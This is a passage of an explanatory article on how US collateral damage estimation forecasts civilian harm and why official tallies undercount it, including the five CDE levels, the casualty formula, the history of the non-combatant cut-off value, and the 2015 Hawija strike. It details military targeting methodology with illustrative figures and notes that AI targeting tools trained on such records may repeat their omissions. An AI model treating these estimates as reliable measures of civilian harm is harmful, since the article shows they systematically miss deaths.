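# How collateral damage estimation has undercounted civilian harm and what AI targeting inherits

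## How a strike is planned and how civilian harm is recorded

Armed forces use collateral damage estimation (CDE) before a strike to judge the risk to civilians and civilian objects near the target. After the strike, the same forces decide whether it harmed any civilians, and they base their official count on those decisions. Journalists and monitoring groups have often found more dead and injured on the ground than the armed forces had either estimated or counted.

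Commanders rely on the estimates when they approve strikes, and governments cite the counts when they defend those strikes. The same records may now shape AI decision-support systems, which detect objects, propose targets or estimate effects for the people who decide whether to strike. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video, is an American example. If developers train or test such a system on records that leave out civilian deaths, it can repeat the omission and still score well.

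### Three legal rules

Three rules in the law of armed conflict apply to every air strike. The rule of distinction forbids attacks aimed at civilians or civilian objects. Attackers must also take feasible precautions by doing what they practicably can to verify the target and to choose weapons, timing and tactics that spare civilians. If commanders still expect civilian harm, the rule of proportionality forbids the attack when that harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

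Whether a precaution is feasible depends on the circumstances. For example, writers with military experience wrote in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, that sending a surveillance drone to check a target may not be feasible if another operation needs the drone more. They think the rule on precautions protects civilians better in practice than the rule on proportionality, because proportionality requires a commander to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which are different in kind and hard to measure.

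Proportionality concerns the harm that the attacker expects when deciding to strike. A strike that kills thirty civilians does not break the rule if the commander reasonably expected three deaths and the target was worth that risk. A strike may also break the rule without killing anyone. The forecast therefore has a legal weight that the later count lacks, and a commander given too low a forecast can rely on it in good faith. But according to Just Security, attackers answer for what they knew or should have known. A commander whose earlier strikes had regularly killed more people than forecast would therefore seem to have less excuse for trusting the next low figure.

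### A planned strike from nomination to assessment

Suppose an armed group keeps rockets in a warehouse at the edge of a town, with a row of houses on one side and a school down the road. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American targeting doctrine, an attack on the warehouse goes through six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the results. Staffs may run some phases at the same time.

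An analyst nominates the warehouse for development as a target and opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages that hold intelligence, planning and legal information. Other analysts add what the building does for the enemy, its exact position and the points where a weapon should hit. If they think they may have misread its function, or that civilians may use it too, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet it. Vetting is optional, and an agency's doubts do not bind the commander. A board then checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and how a force may attack. If the target passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions.

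The school is on a different list, the no-strike list, which covers protected places such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and embassies that forces may not attack without special review. Each American regional command approves its own list, using entries from intelligence agencies and locations that allies and civilian bodies report. If a clinic has not been entered, planners cannot check a strike against it. A listed place can also lose its protection under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the American instruction on CDE. If fighters store weapons in the school, the regional commander or a delegate may take it off the list and approve an attack. Forces can skip that paperwork if they are taking fire from the building, or if intelligence confirms its military use and the strike cannot wait.

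The law does not protect every place on the list. Germany pointed out in a formal reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), that a place may be listed for policy reasons alone, so attacking it does not necessarily violate the law.

Planners now need two kinds of knowledge about the warehouse, positive identification and pattern of life. Positive identification is the judgement, to a required degree of certainty, that the intended target is lawful. American rules have set the standard at "reasonable certainty". When no one can see the target, the rules may call for two forms of verification, such as a phone intercept and earlier intelligence about a meeting in the building. If a drone crew following a suspect loses sight of him, they must identify him again. Pattern of life is what surveillance shows about who uses a place and when. At the warehouse it might show guards arriving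 after dark and children walking past at eight in the morning. A force can correctly identify rockets in the warehouse and still be wrong about whether children are nearby, although, according to the Just Security article, the United States has in the last decade broadened positive identification to include a check for civilians.

Specialists known as weaponeers work out which bomb, fuse and aimpoint would destroy the warehouse. CDE analysts then look for homes, schools and people within reach of the weapon's effects, and ask whether a different weapon or method would spare them. Their imagery should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if the commander grants a waiver and intelligence shows no sign of change. If civilians remain at risk after every adjustment, the analysts predict the number of civilian casualties, called the casualty estimate, with a formula based on population density and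 weapon effects. A strike that clears an earlier level of the method is rated low risk and goes forward without a casualty estimate.

The commander's staff receive a file with the target data, the weapon options, the collateral damage estimate and the odds that enemy defences, weather or mechanical failure will stop the attack. Who may approve the strike depends on the rules of engagement. For years the threshold was usually the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needed approval from a higher authority. In an example from Just Security, an estimate of two civilian deaths might send the decision from a targeting team to a one-star general. The most sensitive cases go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The United States has since dropped the term from its doctrine, but the level of approval still depends on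 how many civilian casualties a command will tolerate. Even when the estimate is below the threshold, the commander must still judge whether the strike is proportionate.

After a target is approved, a tasking order assigns it to a unit. Before the attack, the force checks the target against the latest no-strike list and confirms that the earlier decisions still hold. The crew's mission report, with any video from the weapon or a drone, is the first record of what the strike did.

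Intelligence and operations staff use that material to produce a combat assessment with four parts. The battle damage assessment covers physical and functional damage to the target, the munitions effectiveness assessment covers how the weapons performed, and the third part is a recommendation on whether to attack again. Only the fourth, the collateral damage assessment, covers nearby people and buildings. Staff can therefore correctly report that a strike destroyed the warehouse even when it also killed a family in the house next door.

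If someone reports civilian casualties, or the military's own personnel suspect them, the command may open a civilian harm assessment, in which staff weigh the report against strike logs, imagery and other evidence. Older documents call this a civilian casualty credibility assessment. The official count is largely the sum of the casualties that these assessments accept, so it leaves out deaths that nobody reports or that the reviewers do not find credible.

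### Strikes at short notice

Now suppose the rockets leave the warehouse on a truck, which stops beside a block of flats. American doctrine calls the planned process deliberate targeting and the short-notice one dynamic targeting. Dynamic targeting usually falls within the current 24 hours of operations and has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. An aircraft with both sensors and weapons may be able to perform all six by itself, with a much shorter round of approvals. The intelligence standards are formally the same, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know such a target in less detail before they strike it. Staff may not have had time to establish a pattern of life for the flats.

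The estimate may also come from a pilot, a forward observer or a soldier who directs aircraft from the ground, rather than from certified analysts at an operations centre. This "field" estimate is typically spoken. In the CDE instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this way of estimating as a degraded mode that can increase risk. They want a certified analyst somewhere in the chain of approval and a record of the estimate for later review. Without that record, reviewers cannot compare the estimate with the outcome.

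Troops under attack have even more latitude, because CDE does not limit the right of self-defence. The Just Security article, written to explain these procedures rather than condemn them, acknowledges that civilians face the greatest danger when there is least time to deliberate. It adds that most of the procedures come from counter-insurgency campaigns, and that many would be unworkable in a war against an enemy of similar strength, with more strikes and worse information.

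The two processes overlap. Staff plan "on-call" targets in advance, for example, but normally strike them through the dynamic process when the chance arises. Outsiders know less about dynamic targeting because the armed services restrict the distribution of their detailed manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022).

### The forecast and the tally

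The process produces a forecast of civilian harm before the strike and a tally after it. A forecast that is too low is an underestimate, which better surveillance or a better formula might correct. An undercount is a tally that is too low, and it calls for better investigation.

Some arithmetic shows why neither number is a reliable check on the other. Let *F* be the forecast, *H* the number of civilians whom the strike really hurt and *T* the tally. The underestimate is *H* − *F* and the undercount is *H* − *T*. The military does not observe *H* directly. From its own files it can calculate only the gap between tally and forecast:

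*T* − *F* = (*H* − *F*) − (*H* − *T*)

That gap is the underestimate minus the undercount, so errors of equal size cancel out. The invented cases below show the consequences.

| Forecast | Civilians really hurt | Tally | What the military's two numbers suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | The forecast was 6 too low, which is true |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | The forecast was perfect |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | The forecast was 6 too high |
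| 3 | 6 | 1 | The forecast was 2 too high, when it was 3 too low |

An accurate forecast does not reveal an undercount either, because in the third case officers could reasonably conclude that their precautions had worked or that the residents had been out.

The two errors can also share a cause. A roof that hid a family from a drone before the strike may collapse and hide their bodies from the drone that assesses the damage. If analysts mistook farmers for fighters, the forecast of civilian harm left them out, and the tally may list them as enemy dead. So agreement between the forecast and the tally is weak evidence that both are right.

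Even if civilian harm were counted perfectly, one bad result would not prove that the method is biased, because any forecast of risk will sometimes be wrong. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution commanders that the estimates are not "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". Bias shows up only across many strikes, and to find it analysts need both the forecasts and a count of the harm that does not depend on the military's own view of the strikes.

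### Evidence from outside the military

Such counts, and the evidence used to check official ones, come from three sources. In site investigations, reporters or researchers visit the site of a strike, interview survivors and examine the damage. Journalists and campaigners also obtain military files through freedom-of-information requests, lawsuits or leaks. These files show what officers knew and why they accepted or rejected a report of harm. Monitoring groups such as Airwars, a British organisation, build datasets of individual incidents from local news, social media and other public reports.

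Most of this evidence concerns the United States and Israel. American law lets outsiders demand government documents, and the Pentagon disclosed the 2015 CDE instruction after a freedom-of-information request, even though it is marked as not approved for public release. Long American air campaigns in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria also gave investigators many strikes to examine. Much of what is publicly known about Israeli targeting comes from journalists' interviews with serving and former personnel, especially about the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, where reporters have described AI targeting tools in unusual detail. Outsiders can test little about armed forces that disclose less and whose personnel do not talk to reporters, so the lack of evidence about those forces does not show that they forecast or count civilian harm any better.

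## How planners calculate expected civilian casualties

The American method of collateral damage estimation has five levels. At each of the first four, an analyst draws a zone around the target and looks for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the analyst rates the strike "low" and the analysis normally ends. If there are any, the analyst rates it "high" and moves to the next level, where the zone is usually smaller because the rules restrict the weapon more. Only the fifth level predicts a number of casualties.

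The 2015 instruction, CJCSI 3160.01B, is the latest edition whose full text is known to be public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have since replaced it several times, including in 2021 and, most recently, in July 2024 with 3160.01E. The basic structure has lasted, though the values and some rules may well have changed. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites the 2024 edition and still has lessons on the same five levels, with the same kinds of tables and casualty worksheet.

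The school, in Virginia, trains analysts in five days. They must score at least 80% on both a practical and a written exam to qualify. A NATO centre in Britain and schools in Australia, Canada, France and the Netherlands use the same course material, which means many allied planners also learn the American method.

### The collateral effects radius

The size of the zone depends on the collateral effects radius, the distance from the point of impact within which a weapon poses more than the accepted risk to civilians or buildings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted in their 2009 edition that planners used to call it the "Effective Miss Distance". A Pentagon body, the Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, calculates the radii from weapons tests, combat observations and computer models, and publishes them in tables on a classified network. Analysts measure the radius from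 the aimpoint or from the edge of the target.

Each radius combines the reach of the warhead's most dangerous effect, such as flying fragments, with an allowance for error. Weapons do not always land where they are aimed, and the target may not be exactly where the coordinates put it. The method describes the first problem with a distance called CE90: 90% of weapons should land within that distance of the aimpoint. TLE90 is the matching figure for the target's position. The total error is:

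*TE90* = √(*CE90*² + *TLE90*²)

With invented values of 5 metres for the weapon and 12 metres for the target's position, the total error is 13 metres.

At Levels 1 to 3, planners accept a less than 10% chance of seriously wounding a person who is standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. People outside the zone can therefore still be in some danger when a strike is rated "low". Those just beyond the edge could face a nearly 10% chance of serious wounds if a bomb missed towards them by the full margin built into the radius. The chance would normally be smaller, because most bombs land closer to the aimpoint than that.

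### Levels 1 to 4

| Level | Weapon the radius assumes | Accepted risk | What a "low" rating allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Almost any conventional weapon in the American inventory | Under 10% chance of serious wounds to a person in the open | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2. General analysis | The precision-guided weapon with the largest radius | Same as Level 1 | Precision-guided weapons only |
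| 3. Weaponeering analysis | A particular warhead and fuse setting | Same as Level 1 | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius, under the stated conditions |
| 4. Refined analysis | A particular warhead, normally exploding underground or inside the target | Under 1% structural damage from blast | That warhead, normally with a delayed fuse |
| 5. Casualty analysis | The weapon chosen at the earlier levels | A casualty estimate at or below the NCV | An attack with that weapon, sometimes only by day or by night |

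In the rocket warehouse example from the previous section, suppose the school is 400 metres from the aimpoint and the nearest house is 57 metres away. The radii below are invented because the real ones are classified.

Level 1 uses a single radius, which covers the effects of nearly every non-nuclear weapon that American forces have. If that radius is 600 metres, both the school and the houses are inside the zone and the rating is "1 High". The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this level the most important and complex step because it includes several other checks. The analysis stops if nobody has positively identified the target or the rules of engagement do not allow the attack. The analyst also looks for human shields, chemical, biological or radioactive material that the strike could release, and risks such as flooding or uncontrollable fire. Every building in the zone counts, however small,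 unless it is clearly uninhabitable, like an animal pen or a house without a roof.

If the warehouse also held food for the town, it would be a dual-use target, one with both a military and a civilian purpose. The analyst would then have to estimate casualties regardless of the distance to the nearest house. The method treats everyone inside a dual-use building as a civilian unless there is intelligence to the contrary.

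At Level 2 the analyst assumes a precision-guided weapon but does not yet choose one. The tables give one radius for weapons with a single warhead and another for cluster munitions, each based on the largest in its class. With a radius of 350 metres, the school is no longer in the zone but the houses still are, so the rating is "2 High". The analyst skips this level for unguided bombs and artillery.

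At Level 3, the analyst then assesses a particular warhead and fuse setting. A bomb that explodes on the surface or in the air throws fragments into the open. If a delayed fuse lets it penetrate the ground or a building first, the earth or the building absorbs many of the fragments, and the main danger in the open is debris thrown from the crater or the building. Suppose the delayed fuse reduces the radius to 120 metres, which still includes the houses.

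Level 4 measures harm differently. It assumes that civilians near the target are indoors, where walls give them some protection from fragments, and that the main danger is blast damage that collapses the building and injures them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff justify assuming that civilians are indoors by saying that nobody can accurately predict where passers-by will be. In one passage they set the limit at less than 1% structural damage, but in others they set it at less than a 1% probability of structural damage, which limits the chance of damage rather than the amount.

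The Level 4 radius depends on how well the neighbouring buildings resist blast. If it is 60 metres for the bomb and houses in this example, the zone covers a strip of the nearest house about 3 metres deep, and the rating is "4 High". Using a smaller bomb with a radius of 50 metres, or moving the aimpoint 5 metres further from the house, would leave the house outside the zone and change the rating to "4 Low". The strike could then go forward without anyone calculating how many residents it might hurt.

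Some civilian places, such as tents and cemeteries, have no walls to protect people. If one lies inside the Level 3 zone, the strike needs a casualty estimate even if every building nearby passes Level 4. When analysts know nothing about who uses a tent, they assume it has the population density of a poor rural home.

Analysts have other ways to reduce the risk, though each has a drawback. Most fragments and debris fly forward along a bomb's path, so a crew can approach from a direction that sends the debris away from the houses, but that route may take the aircraft over enemy defences. A bomb that explodes in the air does less blast damage to buildings but more harm to people outside them. If a wall or another building shields a house, the analyst leaves the house out of the casualty estimate. The restrictions accumulate from level to level. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to weigh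 the lower risk to civilians against a higher risk that the attack will fail or endanger their own forces.

For a moving target, such as the truck in the earlier example, the analyst has to predict its distance from nearby buildings at the moment of the explosion. One technique is to draw the radius around each building along the likely route. Striking the truck inside any of those circles would be "high" for that level. The tables are based on the assumption that a guided weapon is about as accurate against a moving target as against a fixed one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask analysts to add their own margin for the truck's speed, its turns and the weapon's time in flight.

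### The Level 5 formula

Suppose that only the larger bomb will destroy the warehouse and that the aimpoint cannot move. The strike now goes to Level 5, where the analyst applies this formula to every civilian building or outdoor area that is still partly inside the zone:

*Casualty estimate* = (*affected square feet* / 1,000) × *population density* × *casualty factor*

The affected area is the total floor area multiplied by the fraction inside the zone, rounded to the nearest 5%. If the house has one floor of 1,500 square feet and a quarter of it is inside, the affected area is 375 square feet.

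Population density is the number of people per 1,000 square feet. Analysts take it from a regional table that lists more than two dozen kinds of place, including slum housing, hospitals, restaurants and stadiums. Each kind of place has separate values for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The public version of the table is blank, so the densities here are illustrative. At four people per 1,000 square feet, the estimate for the house is six people.

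The casualty factor is the share of people in the affected area whom the analyst expects to become casualties. It can only be 1.0 or 0.25. The lower value is for people indoors when no part of their building is in the inner half of the radius. If any part of the building is in the inner half, or if the people are outdoors, the factor is 1.0. The house begins 57 metres from the aimpoint, well beyond the inner half of a 60-metre radius, so its factor is 0.25:

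(375 / 1,000) × 4 × 0.25 = 0.375

The analyst rounds this up to one casualty.

Now suppose that 60 displaced people are sheltering in the house. The density is 40 people per 1,000 square feet, and the same calculation gives 3.75 casualties, which the analyst rounds up to four. The formula counts a quarter of the people as affected and a quarter of those as casualties, or one person in sixteen. The table below shows how the result changes if the same house, about 12 metres deep, is closer to the aimpoint.

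| Distance to the house | Fraction affected | Casualty factor | Estimate with 6 people inside | Estimate with 60 people inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 metres | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375, rounded up to 1 | 3.75, rounded up to 4 |
| 35 metres | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.5, rounded up to 2 | 15 |
| 20 metres | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6 | 60 |

Because the factor has only two values, a small difference in distance can change the estimate substantially. A house that begins 31 metres from the aimpoint gets an estimate of two casualties. At 29 metres, part of the house is in the inner half of the radius and the estimate is six. The number of occupants matters just as much at every distance, but the analyst will enter 40 people per 1,000 square feet only if someone has found out that the house is crowded. Otherwise the analyst uses the table's ordinary figure, and the estimate for the house at 57 metres remains one.

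When several buildings are affected, the analyst adds up their unrounded figures. The analyst then adds any human shields whom the chosen weapon would still endanger, and any casualties that specialist agencies expect from toxic releases or floods. Only the final total is rounded up, so ten such houses at 0.375 each would add up to 3.75 and produce an estimate of four rather than ten. The analyst calculates separate totals for day, night and special events.

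The 2015 glossary borrows a definition of "casualty" meant for military personnel, which includes the injured, the ill and the missing as well as the dead. An estimate of four casualties could therefore mean four dead, four wounded or a mixture, so comparing it with a count of deaths alone would make the forecast look higher than it was.

The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Students at the Joint Targeting School get 105 minutes and a calculator for the practical exam, and the lesson on automated tools comes after both exams. In operations, software speeds up the work. Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, describes a Pentagon program called DCiDE and a more automated successor, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine. The results depend on the data people enter. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn, for example, that automated results are valid only if the positions on the no-strike list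 are accurate.

### Where the density figures come from

Each regional command is responsible for the density tables in its area and may use several tables for one country. The commands pass their requests to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. According to the 2015 instruction, the figures are based on "standard maximum population densities" for each activity and should also reflect local customs. If a command cannot say when people in the area are usually at home or at work, analysts divide day from night at twilight.

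When analysts have better information than the tables, such as surveillance that has established the pattern of life in a particular house, they should use it instead. The refined estimate is valid only while the force maintains positive identification of the target and knows who is nearby.

By 2009, the Joint Chiefs of Staff required commands to keep the tables current, but current information can be hard to get in a war. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that planners had used historical census figures. He was sure the data were very old and had biased the models. He later worked with a university on tools that would use mobile-phone data to show when people were in an area.

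An old census can make an estimate too high if families have since fled the neighbourhood, or too low if they have crowded into a few houses that seemed safe. An underestimate is more dangerous for civilians, because it gives a commander less reason to delay the strike or look again.

### The method's margins of safety

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the result a "conservative" picture of the risk, and many of the rules are cautious. The tables round every radius up. For precision-guided weapons, they are based on the least accurate guidance system that can carry a given warhead, and for cluster munitions, on the widest scatter. If a target has several aimpoints, it takes the rating of the worst one. People the enemy may be using as human shields count as protected when their status is unclear. If even a corner of a house is in the inner half of the radius, everyone in the affected part counts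 as an expected casualty.

These margins mostly guard against errors about the weapon and do much less to correct a mistake about who is inside a building. The final rounding adds less than one casualty to the total for the whole target. A maximum density for a family house may cover a large family, but probably not ten times the usual number of people. The method also excludes some hazards, such as secondary explosions, which could matter a great deal at a warehouse full of rockets.

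Not every rule leads to the higher figure. When analysts cannot tell how a neighbouring building is constructed, they use an average radius rather than the one for the weakest type. When buildings differ in type, analysts may base the radius on the nearest building or the weakest one, or assess each separately. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that a weaker building type can raise the casualty estimate and a stronger one can lower it. Two competent analysts could therefore reach different numbers for the same strike. Analysts have to record their assumptions and explain them to the commander.

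Under the instruction, analysts must never present a Level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count", because there is no exact way to predict who will be near a target. Commanders may also decide that other considerations outweigh the estimate, and they should not use it as the only reason to delay an attack on a lawful target. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), similarly presents the method as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework".

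The warnings do not show that the estimates are cautious on average. Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data* reports that studies in 2010 and 2018 recommended that the military check the method against real-world data.

### What "5 Low" means

Under the 2015 rules, analysts compare the casualty estimate with the NCV. If the estimate is at or below the NCV, the rating is "5 Low". If it is above the NCV at every time of day, the rating is "5 High", and the strike needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they have delegated that power. If it is above the NCV only at some times of day, the analyst restricts the strike to the other times. For example, a strike near a school might have an estimate of 40 by day and zero by night. With an NCV of zero, it would be rated "5 Low" with the note "Night attack only".

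"Low" at this level therefore means that the estimate is within the NCV, which need not be zero. The estimate of one casualty at the house near the warehouse is "high" if the NCV is zero and "low" if it is one. If the NCV is 30, a strike that planners expect to hurt 30 civilians is also "5 Low". The Secretary of Defense or the President sets the NCV for each operation, or leaves it to the regional commander, so it reflects policy as well as law. It can differ greatly between wars and between countries. Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, inferred from one strike in Jabalia that Israel's tolerance for civilian casualties was several times that of the United States in its war against the Islamic State.

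An NCV of zero did not rule out civilian casualties either. A strike that cleared one of the first four levels had no casualty estimate to compare with the limit. At Level 5, estimates were rounded up, so any fraction of a casualty exceeded a limit of zero and made the strike "high", but a senior official could still approve it.

### How American forces used the cut-off value

The history of the NCV comes largely from Defense Daily, and much of it from one participant, Peter Gersten. Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, ran the control cell for Predator drones at the start of the war in Afghanistan and was later a deputy commander in the campaign against the Islamic State. He said commanders judged proportionality without a numerical limit before the attacks of 11 September 2001. That changed after 7 October 2001, when an armed Predator found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar. By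 Gersten's account, a military lawyer in Florida stopped the strike because four people near Omar might have been civilians. Gersten believed they were bodyguards. Omar drove away and the Americans lost him.

Some months later, US Central Command, which ran the war, held a conference to agree on limits in advance. If the limit was six and there were four possible civilians near the target, the commander could attack without arguing with the lawyers again. In Gersten's telling, the NCV's first purpose was to give commanders more freedom, though human rights advocates later defended it as a restraint.

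The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the term NCV was in use by 2011. During much of the Obama administration, the value was zero for most targets, until the rules of engagement loosened at the end of 2016. Important targets had higher values. Gersten said the value was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

Commanders could request a higher NCV. In 2015 and 2016, Gersten sometimes phoned General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for an NCV of about 15 for an urgent strike. Each time, Austin told him to do what he thought best. Gersten saw this as proper trust in a trained commander. It also suggests that the higher review of those strikes rarely included a second assessment of the evidence. Gersten described the calls years later and opposed numerical limits, so his account is weak evidence of how the NCV worked elsewhere.

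### Removal in 2018 and the arguments over it

The Pentagon removed the NCV from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily that officials had not found it "either effective or useful". Instruction 3160.01C, which replaced the 2015 edition, omitted it from the method.

Gersten objected that a number cannot replace a commander's judgement in a fast and confusing situation. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, argued that an NCV of zero demands far more than the rule of proportionality does. He also thought it gave the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities and encouraged fighters to hide among civilians. Deptula is right about the legal standard. Whether the limit caused more deaths than it prevented is an empirical question, and he gave no figures for how many people died because strikes were delayed or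 how many were spared.

Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to less civilian harm. He argued that air commanders are often too far from the people below and need a check that makes them think about the consequences. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch valued the NCV because it forced officials to discuss, before a campaign began, how much civilian harm they would accept. But it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the limits themselves, because a government that sets a low limit is probably asking for restraint in other ways too. Woods himself linked the improvement to a clear message from the top.

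Garlasco, by then an adviser to the Dutch civilian-protection group PAX, also thought the NCV served little purpose, but for a different reason. He said that the military did not check its forecasts against actual deaths, and the limit works only if those forecasts are accurate. If estimates are typically half the true figure, an NCV of 10 will allow strikes that hurt 20 people. Woods doubted the estimates too, but this made him more worried about losing the NCV, because he did not trust the military to measure the harm it caused. They disagreed partly about what a limit is for. Poor estimates make the NCV unreliable as a cap on casualties, but some dangerous strikes will still exceed it and go to a more senior officer, which can help if that officer examines them properly.

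According to Garlasco, a broader approach called civilian harm mitigation replaced the NCV. It covers training, planning, investigation and payments to victims as well as the decision to strike. Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon launched such a strategy in 2022 and the Trump administration ended it in 2025. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel described the administration's changes to Allam, including a lower level of authorisation for lethal force. Analysts still learn to estimate casualties at Level 5, but the public documents do not show what figure, if any, now separates "low" from "high".

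## What the calculation leaves out

The American method estimates casualties among people in known places near the target. It assumes that the weapon will work and that the force has identified the target correctly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 instruction lists several dangers that the calculation leaves out, and most of these omissions make the estimate too low. Mistaken identity and out-of-date information can cause larger errors, because they affect the information analysts enter into the calculation.

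### The stated exclusions

| Left out of the calculation | Effect on the estimate | What the instruction asks for instead |
|---|---|---|
| Passers-by whose presence analysts cannot predict | Too low | Pattern-of-life analysis to find gatherings of civilians |
| Secondary explosions, such as stored munitions or fuel | Too low | Commanders should "remain cognizant" of the added risk |
| Weapon malfunctions and unknown delivery errors | Usually too low, but too high if the weapon is a dud | No separate step |
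| Debris thrown by blast | Too low | No separate step |
| Flat, open ground, where effects can reach further than the tables show | Too low | Commanders should consider the terrain |
| Artillery rounds fired to mark or adjust the aim | Too low | No separate step |
| Tank guns, and aircraft guns and rockets of up to 105 mm | No estimate required | Commanders apply the legal rules directly |

The casualty estimate leaves out passers-by, whether they are in cars or on foot. In the warehouse example, twenty pedestrians would add nothing to the estimate, even if they were closer to the bomb than the nearest house. If surveillance has shown that children walk past at eight each morning, planners can choose another hour. Without that surveillance, the estimate is the same whether the street is busy or empty.

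The collateral effects radius allows for a bomb's normal inaccuracy but not for a failure of its guidance. If one bomb in a hundred goes badly astray in a town, and a stray bomb hurts 30 people on average, this risk alone adds an average of 0.3 casualties per bomb. Analysts would round a fraction of that size up to one if it came from a nearby house, but they do not count it when it comes from a malfunction. Malfunctions can also make an estimate too high, since a dud may hurt nobody, but an estimate of zero can only err by being too low.

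At Level 4, analysts check whether the blast would damage the structure of neighbouring buildings, but they do not account for blast debris. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the effects of this debris "have not been characterized", although forces have seen in operations that it is a significant hazard to civilians. Flying masonry or glass may therefore still endanger people near a building that passes Level 4.

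The "field" estimate, which a pilot or a soldier on the ground makes under time pressure, is cruder but not always lower. Commands do not usually authorise Level 4 analysis for it, so the person making it normally uses the larger radii of the earlier levels. Those radii allow a wider margin for the weapon's effects, but that person may know much less about who is in the nearby buildings, and the estimate can still miss a house full of people inside the radius.

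### Secondary explosions at Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq. Planners expected no civilian casualties. A Dutch commission of inquiry, the Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025), later traced how they reached that estimate.

American analysts had located the factory in December 2014. It stood in an industrial zone where people worked and lived, some of them displaced from elsewhere. Three residential districts formed a half circle around it. The CIA confirmed the target from four human sources but noted "the potential for collateral damage based on the adjacent residential neighbourhood".

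The first plan called for five 500-pound-class bombs, and analysts rated it "5 High". Because the campaign's NCV was zero, planners replaced four of the heavy bombs with five 250-pound bombs whose casings produced fewer fragments. The rating fell to "5 Low", with an estimate of one casualty by day (the site's guard) and none at night. The calculations showed that the bombs would damage other commercial buildings only 12 to 15 metres away. The night-time estimate of zero suggests that planners thought those buildings would be empty.

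On 29 May, a coalition board reviewed the target. Its papers recorded about six detections of homemade explosives at the site, but no quantity. The papers listed the warehouses to the east and west as the collateral concern and classed the factory as "single-use", or purely military.

The bombs set off the explosives in the factory. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike and Lays Out* (2025) puts the civilian death toll at 70 or more. Researchers from PAX, Utrecht University and the Iraqi organisation Al-Ghad found at least 85 deaths and reports of damage to 6,000 homes and 1,200 businesses, according to The Intercept (2022). Airwars had earlier put the damage at 400 to 500 buildings.

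Central Command's chief of targets defended the estimate as "perfectly accurate" in emails that The Intercept found among the Pentagon's civilian casualty files. His staff had spent hours reworking the plan to make it "executable". The method did not cover secondary explosions, and he wrote that nobody could have predicted an explosion of that size.

His defence shows that the staff followed the rules, but they still forecast zero deaths for a strike that killed dozens. When an explosion is hard to predict, planners have reason to give a range or a warning rather than forecast zero. Sarah Holewinski Yager of Human Rights Watch told The Intercept that planners could at least know that explosives were present and roughly how large a blast they might cause. The method already adds specialists' casualty figures for toxic releases, but it has no equivalent step for a bomb factory.

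Airwars found a Dutch foreign ministry email from June 2015 with an estimate that the factory had probably held more than 18,060 kilograms of explosives. The date does not establish that planners had the figure before the strike. It does give an idea of what they left out. The distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the mass of explosive, and a 500-pound bomb contains about 90 kilograms. If 18,000 kilograms of equally powerful explosive went off at once, the blast would reach this many times further:

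∛(18,000 / 90) ≈ 5.8

The affected radius would grow from 60 metres for the bomb to about 350 metres for the stored explosives, making the affected area about 34 times as large. That is far enough to reach many buildings that planners had not needed to consider.

The commission concluded that the Americans had followed all six phases of their targeting process. But it found few records of the estimate, and it could not establish how long analysts had watched the site or whether they had studied civilian life nearby. The American inquiry had noted that only three of 13 image scans of the factory showed activity.

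The commission also found that the Netherlands had been aware of the risks, according to DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). Yet Just Security reports that the Dutch had no intelligence of their own on the target and could not check what the Americans gave them. They also had no military lawyer on hand to advise the officer who could refuse a strike on their behalf. The morning after the attack, the Dutch detachment commander ticked "no" on a form that asked about suspected civilian harm because he had seen no "hard evidence", so the first Dutch record matched the forecast of zero.

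The coalition had applied the 2012 edition of the instruction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued the next edition six months after the strike and said it included lessons from the campaign against the Islamic State. It still excluded secondary explosions, on the grounds that no one can consistently measure or predict them.

### People inside the target

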